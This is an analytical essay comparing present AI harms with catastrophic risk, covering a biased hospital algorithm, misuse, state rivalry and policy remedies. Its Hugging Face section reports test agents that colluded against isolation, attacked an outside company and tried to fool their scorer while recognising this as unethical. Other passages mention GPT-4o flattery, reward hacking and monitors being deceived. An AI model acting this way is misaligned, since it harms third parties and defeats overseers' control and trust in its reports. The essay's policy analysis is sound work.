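The system might pursue something its builders never intended. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ideas from Nick Bostrom that support this fear. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a very capable one need not share human values. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. In an example attributed to Marvin Minsky, an AI asked to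 prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

Minsky's example does not require a competitor, and it does not show how likely such a takeover is. With a single developer, the danger depends on whether the developer can discover a wrong goal before giving the system any power. Nobody can reliably do this yet, partly because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

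One reply is that a careful developer with no rival about to overtake it could leave the system switched off until researchers had solved the problem, even if that took 50 years. If it would wait that long, racing is what turns an unsolved research problem into a catastrophe, and ending the race would remove most of the risk.

However, the developer also has to know when to stop waiting. Suppose the system has a hidden fault that nobody manages to repair, and the developer reviews the system once a year. Each review has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring it safe, and one such error is enough for the developer to switch it on. If the errors are independent, the chance of this happening within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a test that catches the fault one year is likely to catch it the next.

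It would also have good reasons not to wait indefinitely. If the system could cure diseases, people would die while it was switched off, and the regulator would hear from patients as well as safety researchers. Researchers may also be unable to learn some things about controlling very capable systems without building them, so the research itself carries some risk.

The reply is therefore partly right. Ending a race would give researchers more time for safety work, which should lower the risk. The remaining risk depends on how hard the technical problem is. The single developer would probably succeed if ten years of patient work could solve it, but if no test can ever establish what such a system will do once it has power, waiting would delay the risk without reducing it.

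### The hospital algorithm

Brauner and Chan also blame this technical problem for present harms, and give the example of the US health-care algorithm that discriminated against Black patients. If they are right, present and catastrophic harms share a cause that the usual list of racing, secrecy and weak accountability leaves out.

Hospitals and insurers use such algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. The industry estimates that such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, which automatically selected anyone above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white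 patients 3.8. Without this disparity, 46.5% of the selected patients would have been Black, rather than 17.7%.

The bias came from using cost as a stand-in for need. Black patients in the sample cost slightly more on average than white patients, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, but they were much sicker, with 1.9 active chronic illnesses compared with 1.2. That comes to about $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients. The comparison is crude because some illnesses cost far more to treat than others, but it shows how cost could understate Black patients' need.

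Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* gives several likely reasons for the lower spending. For example, poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor, and Black patients who experience bias trust their doctors less and ask for less care. The designers probably used cost because it was convenient. Obermeyer told the magazine that many data sets include cost and that nobody has to clean the data first.

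This is a poor example of a problem that nobody knows how to solve, because the designers could have made the algorithm predict illness instead of cost. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The careful developer in the thought experiment would probably have caught the fault by comparing patients by race before selling the algorithm, and a regulator could have required that comparison.

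Racing does not seem to have been necessary either, since Obermeyer and colleagues write that non-profit medical centres and government agencies had widely adopted the same approach. Stronger accountability could have corrected the mistake of using cost as a measure of health needs, but nobody yet knows how to correct the problem the careful developer faces.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident is closer to the failure that AI safety researchers fear. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which had no part in running the test.

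*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the main purpose of the attack was apparently to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. The agents already had a way to produce the required answers without solving the problems, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of the safety research group Redwood Research. Early reports, such as one by The Decoder, had said that the aim was to steal the answers.

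Wijk and colleagues read the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, and concluded that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents using the shared message board during the main attack joined in anyway. METR (2025) had reported a milder form of this behaviour the year before, when AI systems cheated on its tests despite recognising that users did not want them to.

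The incident and the hospital algorithm have one thing in common, which is that a convenient measure took the place of what people wanted:

| | Health-care algorithm | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| What people wanted | Extra care for the sickest patients | A fair test of the agents' skill |
| The measure that replaced it | Cost of care | A pass from the automatic scorer |
| What the system did | Predicted costs | Attacked another company to learn how to get a pass |
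| Who turned the output into harm | The hospital, by using the scores | The agents themselves |
| Known remedy | Predict illness and compare results by race | Better isolation and monitoring, which limit the damage but don't stop agents from trying |

The algorithm never acted on its own against its operators' limits. To fail as the agents did, it would have had to break into the hospital's accounts and change the costs that staff used to check its predictions. The hospital could replace the algorithm at any time, and the algorithm had no way to stop it. Loss of control becomes possible only when a system can act on its own to get around the people in charge.

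On the mechanism test, the two failures therefore share only their first step. A better measure would have corrected much of the algorithm's bias. A better scorer might have removed the agents' reason for attacking Hugging Face, but agents that break their limits for one purpose may also break them for another.

GPT-4o's flattery of users in 2025 would have been a better example for Brauner and Chan's argument. The model had learned to get a thumbs-up instead of helping people, which resembles reward hacking. OpenAI says it has patched most of the reward hacks it has observed but that "some hacks can still slip through" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A reliable way to prevent reward hacking might make chatbots flatter less and agents cheat less, so these two problems do seem to share a technical cause.

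That conclusion is still tentative because nobody has established exactly how training led the agents to behave this way. METR has asked AI companies to investigate this systematically, and has documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major companies.

Weak controls also contributed to the attack. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, and the company did not discover that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack peaked. The models also lacked some safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products. A strictly supervised developer might have stopped the agents within hours, but the agents would still have tried to cheat.

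The evidence that racing contributed is weaker. The model that mainly drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so it had no launch date. OpenAI may have neglected its monitoring while hurrying to develop better models, but that is only an inference.

### People who want to cause harm

An AI system that does exactly what its users intend could still help a user kill millions of people. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) warn that powerful AI could make it easier to design a dangerous pathogen. They admit that this is speculative, but cite AI's success in predicting how proteins fold as a reason to take it seriously.

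Rules for companies can reduce this risk. A developer decides who may use its model and which requests the model should refuse, and it is responsible for protecting the weights from theft. The threat of a fine or a lawsuit may make it more careful about all three. But the attacker may not fear a lawsuit, and the developer can do little once someone has a copy of the weights.

Suppose 200 groups a year seek an AI system's help with a biological weapon and the developer's safeguards block 99% of them. Two groups still get help. A government that wants to stop them needs other defences, such as police work, checks on orders for dangerous biological materials and faster vaccine production. These would protect people whether the groups used a careful developer's model, a careless developer's model or no AI at all.

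Malice is a shared cause of present and catastrophic harms. A man who makes sexual images of a classmate and a terrorist who wants to start an epidemic may both rely on a model whose weights anyone can download. Withholding a new model's weights could hinder both, but most other remedies address only one of the two harms, such as removing images from websites or developing vaccines.

### Rivalry between states

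The single developer has no competitors, but the country it is based in may have enemies. Governments that compete to build AI first are racing just as companies do. Other rivalries, such as those over territory or nuclear weapons, existed long before AI and would continue if nobody were racing to build it.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways AI could make these older conflicts more dangerous. Tension over AI between two nuclear powers could become military and make a first strike more likely. A state could also use AI to break into its enemy's secret systems or protect its own, which might upset the balance that has deterred both from attacking. Rivalry could lead states to develop biological weapons. The international convention against such weapons is poorly equipped to stop them, since by Toby Ord's estimate its annual budget was only $1.4 million, less than an average McDonald's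 restaurant's.

Corporate accountability has limited influence over these conflicts. A regulator can punish a company for selling an army a faulty targeting system, but not a foreign government for using a reliable one to start a war. Rules for companies also often exempt military work, as the EU's AI Act does for systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the thought experiment, the strict regulator might be part of the same government that wants the weapon.

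A government could also turn a well-controlled AI system against its own citizens. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely. They count this as an existential catastrophe because, following Ord, they define existential risk as a threat to "humanity's longterm potential", which people could lose without dying out. This could happen even if the developer had tested the system properly and reported everything to its regulator. The government itself would have to be held accountable, which could be very hard if it can watch everyone.

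### Present harms that add up to a catastrophe

Some researchers link present harms to catastrophe without assuming that the two share a cause. Kasirzadeh defines existential risks as possible outcomes that would lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. She distinguishes two types that AI could pose. A decisive risk involves an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

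Her example is set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust their governments riot. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society might have survived each of these problems separately.

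Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make the more modest claim that the AI of 2022 was already an "existential risk factor". This is Ord's term for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or people less able to respond to one, even if it could not cause one directly. War between great powers is the usual example. Social media algorithms promote posts that make people angry, which may deepen political divisions and make it harder to pass laws against serious dangers. False claims about vaccines spread online during the Covid-19 pandemic, and similar claims could lead to far more deaths in a deadlier pandemic.

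These accounts describe a causal chain rather than a common cause. In an example with invented numbers, there is a 2% chance of an extremely deadly pandemic over the next decade. If people trust public health advice, the response has a 10% chance of failing, so the chance of a catastrophe is 0.2%. If AI-generated falsehoods weaken that trust and raise the chance of failure to 15%, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.3%. Removing the falsehoods would cut the risk by a third.

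This gives people who fear catastrophe a reason to care about some present harms, but not all of them equally. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications, and her scenario concentrates on those that could affect whole systems. Falsehoods about vaccines could directly weaken the response to a pandemic, while the biased hospital algorithm would weaken it only indirectly, perhaps by making Black patients trust hospitals less. The injury to those patients is reason enough to oppose the algorithm, and a campaigner who relied mainly on its possible contribution to extinction would have a weaker case.

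The accounts also do not establish how strong the links are. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe possible pathways and mostly leave out AI's benefits, so they don't estimate whether AI makes catastrophe more likely on balance. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the final shock is a huge cyberattack, so preventing it could avert or delay the collapse even if nobody repaired the earlier damage.

The main objection is that societies recover. Civilisations have collapsed many times without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected than past civilisations, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. Covid-19 is a mixed example, though, because international connections also helped scientists share data and develop vaccines within a year.

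The risk of an accumulative catastrophe depends largely on whether harm builds up faster than people can repair it. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience and AI removes five a year. If repairs restore six a year, no damage accumulates. If they restore only four, the society loses half its resilience in 50 years. Kasirzadeh expects each disruption to make the next harder to correct, so the decline could speed up. Nobody has measured either rate, and she calls for simulations and better monitoring to test the idea. Until someone does this work, it is hard to assess her claim that the accumulative account is no less plausible than the decisive one.

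The objection also applies more strongly to existential risk than to catastrophic risk in general. A collapse that killed 500 million people and took a century to repair would not be existential by Kasirzadeh's definition, because humanity would have recovered. But it would still be a catastrophe, and present harms could have helped to cause it.

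## Whether the same remedies serve both

Two harms can share a cause but need different remedies. At Texas City, BP reduced everyday injuries without making an explosion less likely, although careless management may have contributed to both. Brauner and Chan proposed four interventions against the root causes of AI harm: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for safety. Whether each would reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk depends largely on who would have to comply and what they would have to check. The same is true of the coordinated slowdown that AI company leaders and employees called for in 2026.

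### Oversight of computing power and data

Brauner and Chan complain that private companies have "free rein over computing power and data", while the public has almost no say in what those companies build. They suggest that governments monitor when anyone uses a large amount of computing power and for what purpose.

Training compute is a promising basis for measures against catastrophic risk because regulators can act on it before a model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a developer can estimate in advance how much computing power it will need for training, and that the companies running the data centres may be able to check the figure. A regulator who learns of a huge planned training run could demand a safety plan before it starts.

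However, developers can get around a threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), all three jurisdictions it examined rely on figures that developers report themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes ways to get a frontier model without crossing the threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model (training it further) or giving a model much more computing power when it answers questions. No existing threshold imposes duties on developers for the computing power they use after training. A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over three years.

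Most present harms come from systems far below any such limit. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a hiring system trained on 1,000 earlier applicants to score recorded job interviews. If its training took 10¹⁸ calculations, one ten-millionth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, the system could reject every woman who applied without coming to the regulator's attention. Lowering the threshold is not practical. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that a limit strict enough to stop harmful uses of small models would also disrupt ordinary academic and business work.

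A model's training is also a poor guide to how many people it affects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists this among the weaknesses of thresholds based on training, since a small model that thousands of employers use may do more harm than a huge one that hardly anyone uses.

Oversight of data suits present harms better because it can apply to systems of any size. A hospital that had to justify its training data to patients might have had to explain why it used past spending to measure medical need. Brauner and Chan note that the people most affected by welfare systems had little say in automating them, and a welfare office could consult claimants without measuring computing power. But the public may approve a harmful system if it wants suspected fraudsters treated harshly, as many Dutch politicians did, so the people at risk need their own say. Oversight of data would do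 little about loss of control, though limits on hazardous biological data could help prevent attacks.

Monitoring computing power and overseeing data are separate interventions, though Brauner and Chan present them as one. Monitoring computing power mainly addresses catastrophic risk, while overseeing data mainly addresses present harms, and a government could adopt either without the other.

### Independent audits

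Independent auditors have already found bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan hope that they could also catch AI systems that subvert human control or copy themselves. But auditors would need different access and skills for these tasks:

| | Audit for discrimination | Audit for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor needs | Records of decisions about real people, including their race or sex | The model itself, including a version without its usual refusals |
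| Skills | Statistics, discrimination law and knowledge of the business | Biology, computer security and testing of AI models |
| When it is most useful | Before use and regularly afterwards, as applicants and decisions change | Before the developer releases the model or uses it internally |
| What the auditor can publish | Most of the results, without names | The conclusion, but not details that would help an attacker |

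An auditor can look for discrimination without understanding the model. If a bank's software wrongly rejects 8% of creditworthy women and 4% of creditworthy men, an auditor with records of about 550 creditworthy applicants of each sex would have roughly an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It is harder to identify which rejected applicants were creditworthy, perhaps from how they repaid other lenders. These methods would not help the auditor discover whether a frontier model can design a virus.

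The choice of whom to audit matters at least as much. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose outside assessments of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. Those assessments would not cover a bank that built its own lending software, or a tax office.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) notes that most developers' safety frameworks focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set no level of discrimination at which the company must act. An auditor who checked only whether a frontier developer followed its own framework could therefore approve a model that systematically disadvantaged Black users. But NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. So a single framework can cover both present and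 catastrophic harms if a company or legislature wants it to.

A narrow audit could make present harms worse if it reassured people too much. A hospital might see that independent auditors had approved a model and skip its own tests for bias, not knowing that the auditors had tested only for weapons and cyberattacks. An audit certificate should therefore state what the auditors tested and what they left out.

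Some parts of an auditing system would serve both purposes. Any auditor needs independence from the company, a legal right to see evidence, and standards for reporting its findings. A legislature could establish these once for different specialists to use. Audits are the most likely of the four interventions to pass the remedy test, but only if the law requires both kinds of audit and covers organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it.

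### Human oversight of critical decisions

In the hiring example, the system analyzes each applicant's video, transcribes the answers and scores the person's fit for the job from 0 to 100. No person takes part in the evaluation, and the main risk is unfair discrimination. A recruiter who watched some of the videos could notice that a strong candidate had received a low score, perhaps because of her accent, and invite her to an interview.

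But a recruiter who sees one applicant at a time can't easily tell that the system marks down a whole group. He may share its biases, and if he knows the score before he watches the video, he may just agree with it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists time-to-hire among the outcomes of the task, and an employer that wants to fill jobs quickly has a reason to keep the recruiter's review short. In the Dutch benefits scandal, officials reviewed the selected files, and some families were still ruined. For human oversight to help, the reviewer needs time, reasons for the score and permission to overrule it. Applicants also need a way to appeal.

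Powerful AI agents are difficult for people to review mostly because they act so quickly. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing them all would take about 833 hours, which would require more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. The company would probably let another AI system choose the few actions that people check. Safety would then depend on whether that system could recognise dangerous actions and whether the agents could deceive it.

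Safety and ethics researchers study different versions of the problem. Silva counted 113 safety papers on scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves, and 70 ethics papers on contestability and recourse, which means ways for people to challenge decisions made about them. Better supervision of a very capable system would not give a rejected applicant a right to appeal, and such a right would be useless after a catastrophe.

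Brauner and Chan also want people to avoid very risky uses altogether, such as lethal autonomous weapons. An effective ban would reduce catastrophic risk without relying on anybody's attention, and it would protect soldiers and civilians whom a faulty weapon might kill now. One measure plausibly reduces both present and catastrophic harms for this narrow class of uses, though it would not help job applicants.

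### Shifting money towards safety

Fourth, Brauner and Chan propose that companies spend less on making AI smarter and more on making it safer, making it more transparent, and studying its effects on society. They also want much more public funding for researchers outside the industry, because companies may cut their safety budgets when the market changes.

Both kinds of safety research can grow if the money comes out of work on capabilities. A company that moved $100 million out of that work could give $50 million to research on loss of control and $50 million to research on discrimination, without cutting either. A foundation with a fixed safety budget would still have to choose between the two, so the distraction charge applies to the proposal unless the money comes from work on capabilities.

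Whether a remedy serves both also depends on what counts as safety. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams handling harm from existing products. A company that did both could truthfully say it was spending more on safety while its users became less safe.

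Research money can also go to work that is only loosely connected to either kind of harm. Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's study, 72% were about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Alignment training can make a model less dangerous, but it can also attract customers by making a chatbot follow instructions better, so a company might have paid for it anyway. Public money would therefore do more good if spent on things companies have little reason to fund, such as compensation for victims or tests that might delay a launch.

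### A coordinated slowdown

A slowdown would directly reduce racing. If every leading developer agreed to wait, each could test its models for longer without falling behind. The delay could substantially reduce catastrophic risk if safety research progresses in that time. It could also give companies more time to find faults in a chatbot, though they would have to run tests that could reveal them.

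Proposals for international agreements usually define the limit by computing power but disagree about where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. These four would prohibit training at points ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations, a thousandfold difference. The strictest would require licensing or monitoring of groups of chips as small as 16 Nvidia H100s. A hospital or tax office could still train a discriminatory model on one ordinary computer.

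A pause in training also wouldn't stop companies from selling the models they already have. A developer that can't build a better model might instead compete by persuading more schools, hospitals and employers to use its current one. If nobody tests how the model affects people there, present harms could increase during the pause. A limit on training would therefore need to come with rules about how existing models are used.

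Cooperation among the leading companies can also concentrate power. Suppose an agreement requires every developer to pay $20 million a year for security and audits. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion a year, but 40% for one earning $50 million. The smaller company might drop out, leaving customers with fewer alternatives and politicians facing fewer but stronger lobbies. Fewer developers are easier to supervise, but this helps against catastrophic risk only as long as the supervisor remains independent of them.

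Bristow and colleagues report that critics of extinction talk fear strict rules would hold back competitors and lock in the advantages of large corporations. A government could ease the race while reducing this danger if it set the pace itself instead of leaving that to the companies, helped small developers pay for audits, and forbade the leading companies to coordinate on prices.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the few papers that discuss both fields or the tensions between them. The papers that mention racing largely agree that competition undermines precautions. They disagree mainly about whether the remedy, cooperation between companies or states, can be made credible and enforceable.

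### Safeguards that work against each other

A measure that reduces one kind of harm can cause another. To stop a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions or writing abuse, a developer may train a classifier to recognise harmful text. Silva cites several papers which found that such classifiers, and other methods of making language models less toxic, harm speakers of African American English in particular. For instance, a classifier may mistake their ordinary speech for abuse.

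Suppose a safety classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages in standard English and 3% in African American English. Out of a million harmless messages in each, it blocks 10,000 and 30,000. If the developer makes the classifier stricter to catch rare requests for help with weapons, and both error rates double, it blocks 20,000 and 60,000. The chance of an attack may fall, but the gap between the two groups grows from 20,000 wrongly blocked messages to 40,000.

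The developer could avoid this conflict by training the classifier on more examples of African American English, or by using a narrow classifier for weapons and a more lenient one for rude language. But it has to look for the problem first, and a team that tests only how many dangerous requests get through would miss it.

Privacy can similarly conflict with safety. A private model reveals little about the people in its training data, and a robust one keeps working when someone tampers with its input. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a mathematical result that training a model to be both is harder than training it to be only one. They recommend systematically studying how such safeguards interact and who suffers when they conflict.

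The sharpest disagreement is over publishing model weights, which helps both researchers and criminals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as one about how much centralised control over AI is justified. Open and closed models protect against different harms, so somebody has to decide which harm matters more in a given case.

### Critics of "address both"

Some critics reject the idea that the two fields need to be reconciled. In her July 2023 essay *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*, the linguist Emily Bender, one of the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers, argued that ethics and safety research could not have split because they were never united, having begun with different questions in different disciplines.

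Bristow and colleagues cite the essay for two stronger criticisms. One is that concern about uncontrollable AI has its roots in eugenics. The other is that elites focus on extinction because AI is unlikely to harm them until it has harmed everyone else. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made the eugenics argument at length in 2024, tracing the ideas of prominent safety thinkers to an older tradition of ranking people by intelligence.

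Bender is right about the history, but the shared-causes claim doesn't depend on it. Racing could lead to both abusive chatbots and dangerous agents even if the researchers who study each had never met. The argument about eugenics doesn't refute the claim either, because the origin of an idea doesn't determine whether it is true. We need experiments and incident reports to find out whether an AI agent can escape its controls.

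Bristow and colleagues make a related reply using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, which is a general idea such as justice, and a conception, which is one detailed interpretation of it. People can want AI to be safe without accepting a particular group's beliefs about superintelligence or humanity's distant future. On this view, critics should say which parts of the safety agenda depend on those beliefs.

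The history between ethics and safety researchers still affects trust. According to Bristow and colleagues, some people who worried about extinction dismissed bias and discrimination as "pet issues" or as less serious than their own concerns, and companies penalised some of the researchers who raised them. Researchers who experienced this have good reason to ask what they would gain from an alliance. Bristow and colleagues report that, as a first step, some ethics researchers would like safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits AI companies whether or not the danger is real.

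Another objection is that shared language lets one side set the agenda. If everyone campaigns for "AI safety", whoever defines safety decides which harms receive money and attention. The danger is greater when some members of the alliance think extinction outweighs everything else. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying in 2023 that other issues no longer matter once everyone is extinct. Someone who reasons like this might support work on discrimination while money is plentiful but drop it as soon as money runs short.

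The UK's AI Safety Institute seems to illustrate the problem. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as Fortune (2025) reported. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change. But a press release from his department, DSIT (2025), called the announcement a "reset".

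The government kept the present harms that it could describe as matters of crime or security and left out discrimination, so it did not simply choose catastrophic risk over present harm. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) listed the institute's concerns as including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and fraud and child sexual abuse, for which criminals already use AI. According to Fortune, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted that it had focused on security from the start. If so, the new name mainly made an existing choice explicit. Ministers decided on the change, and there is no sign that safety researchers asked them to exclude bias.

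The case still supports the objection, because a broad word like "safety" did not protect work on bias. Bristow and colleagues suggest that institutions assign different concerns to different teams. A legislature could go further by giving each team its own budget and legal duties. A minister would then need a new law, rather than a press release, to stop an institute from testing for discrimination.

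### What the research literature shows

Three recent studies measured how far apart AI ethics and AI safety research are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of papers as disengaged from the dispute between the fields, though this figure is mostly not a sign of mutual hostility. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their language model could score only how much a paper said about the other field and how far it combined the two. A paper on making image recognition work in fog counts as disengaged because it is about something else. About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field.

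Only 32 papers openly tried to discredit the other field, and this was about four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers (1.48% compared with 0.34%). Another 72 discussed both fields' concerns without really connecting them.

Ethics and safety researchers both write about transparency and governance, but for different purposes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found, for example, that ethics researchers want to know where training data came from because it may contain copyrighted or abusive material, while safety researchers ask what the data enables a model to do and how much of it the model memorises. A developer that disclosed its data could help both groups, but the same disclosure might not satisfy both. A list of sources might be enough for an artist looking for her work, while a researcher studying memorisation would need the data itself.

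Roytburg and Miller found that the links between the fields depend on very few people. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one field rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. But the subjects overlap more than the collaborations do. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used key terms from both fields.

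Silva examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, using language models to classify their titles and abstracts. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities, and only eight mentioned race. This is partly because Silva classified most work on social bias in language models as ethics rather than safety. A separate measure avoids that problem. Of 254 papers that focused on race in either field, only three used the vocabulary of safety to describe racial harm.

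The study also found that only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. That figure probably understates interest in catastrophic risk. Adding the 113 papers on scalable oversight raises the share to 6.5%, still far below what one would expect from a field concerned only with extinction. Much interpretability research may also be motivated by concern about loss of control, and the study left out preprints and company reports, where safety researchers publish a great deal.

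These numbers complicate the distraction charge. Safety papers increased from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, and their share of all accepted papers stayed between 5% and 7%. Safety research evidently did not displace ethics research at these conferences as a whole. It may still have attracted students or grants that would otherwise have gone to ethics, and paper counts don't measure how legislators divide their time.

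None of the three studies can establish whether present and catastrophic AI harms share causes. Lung and heart specialists may publish in different journals and rarely write papers together, but smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease. Researchers have to study the AI harms themselves to find out what causes them.

Publication patterns are better evidence about whether anyone would notice when remedies conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 59 papers as treating a problem as one for both ethics and safety. None of these was about making models robust against attacks, although about a fifth of the papers they classed as disengaged were. In Silva's study, only 0.4% of the safety papers drew on audits and only 0.8% on systems in use. A researcher who tests a new filter only on a standard set of dangerous requests is unlikely to find out whose ordinary messages it blocks.
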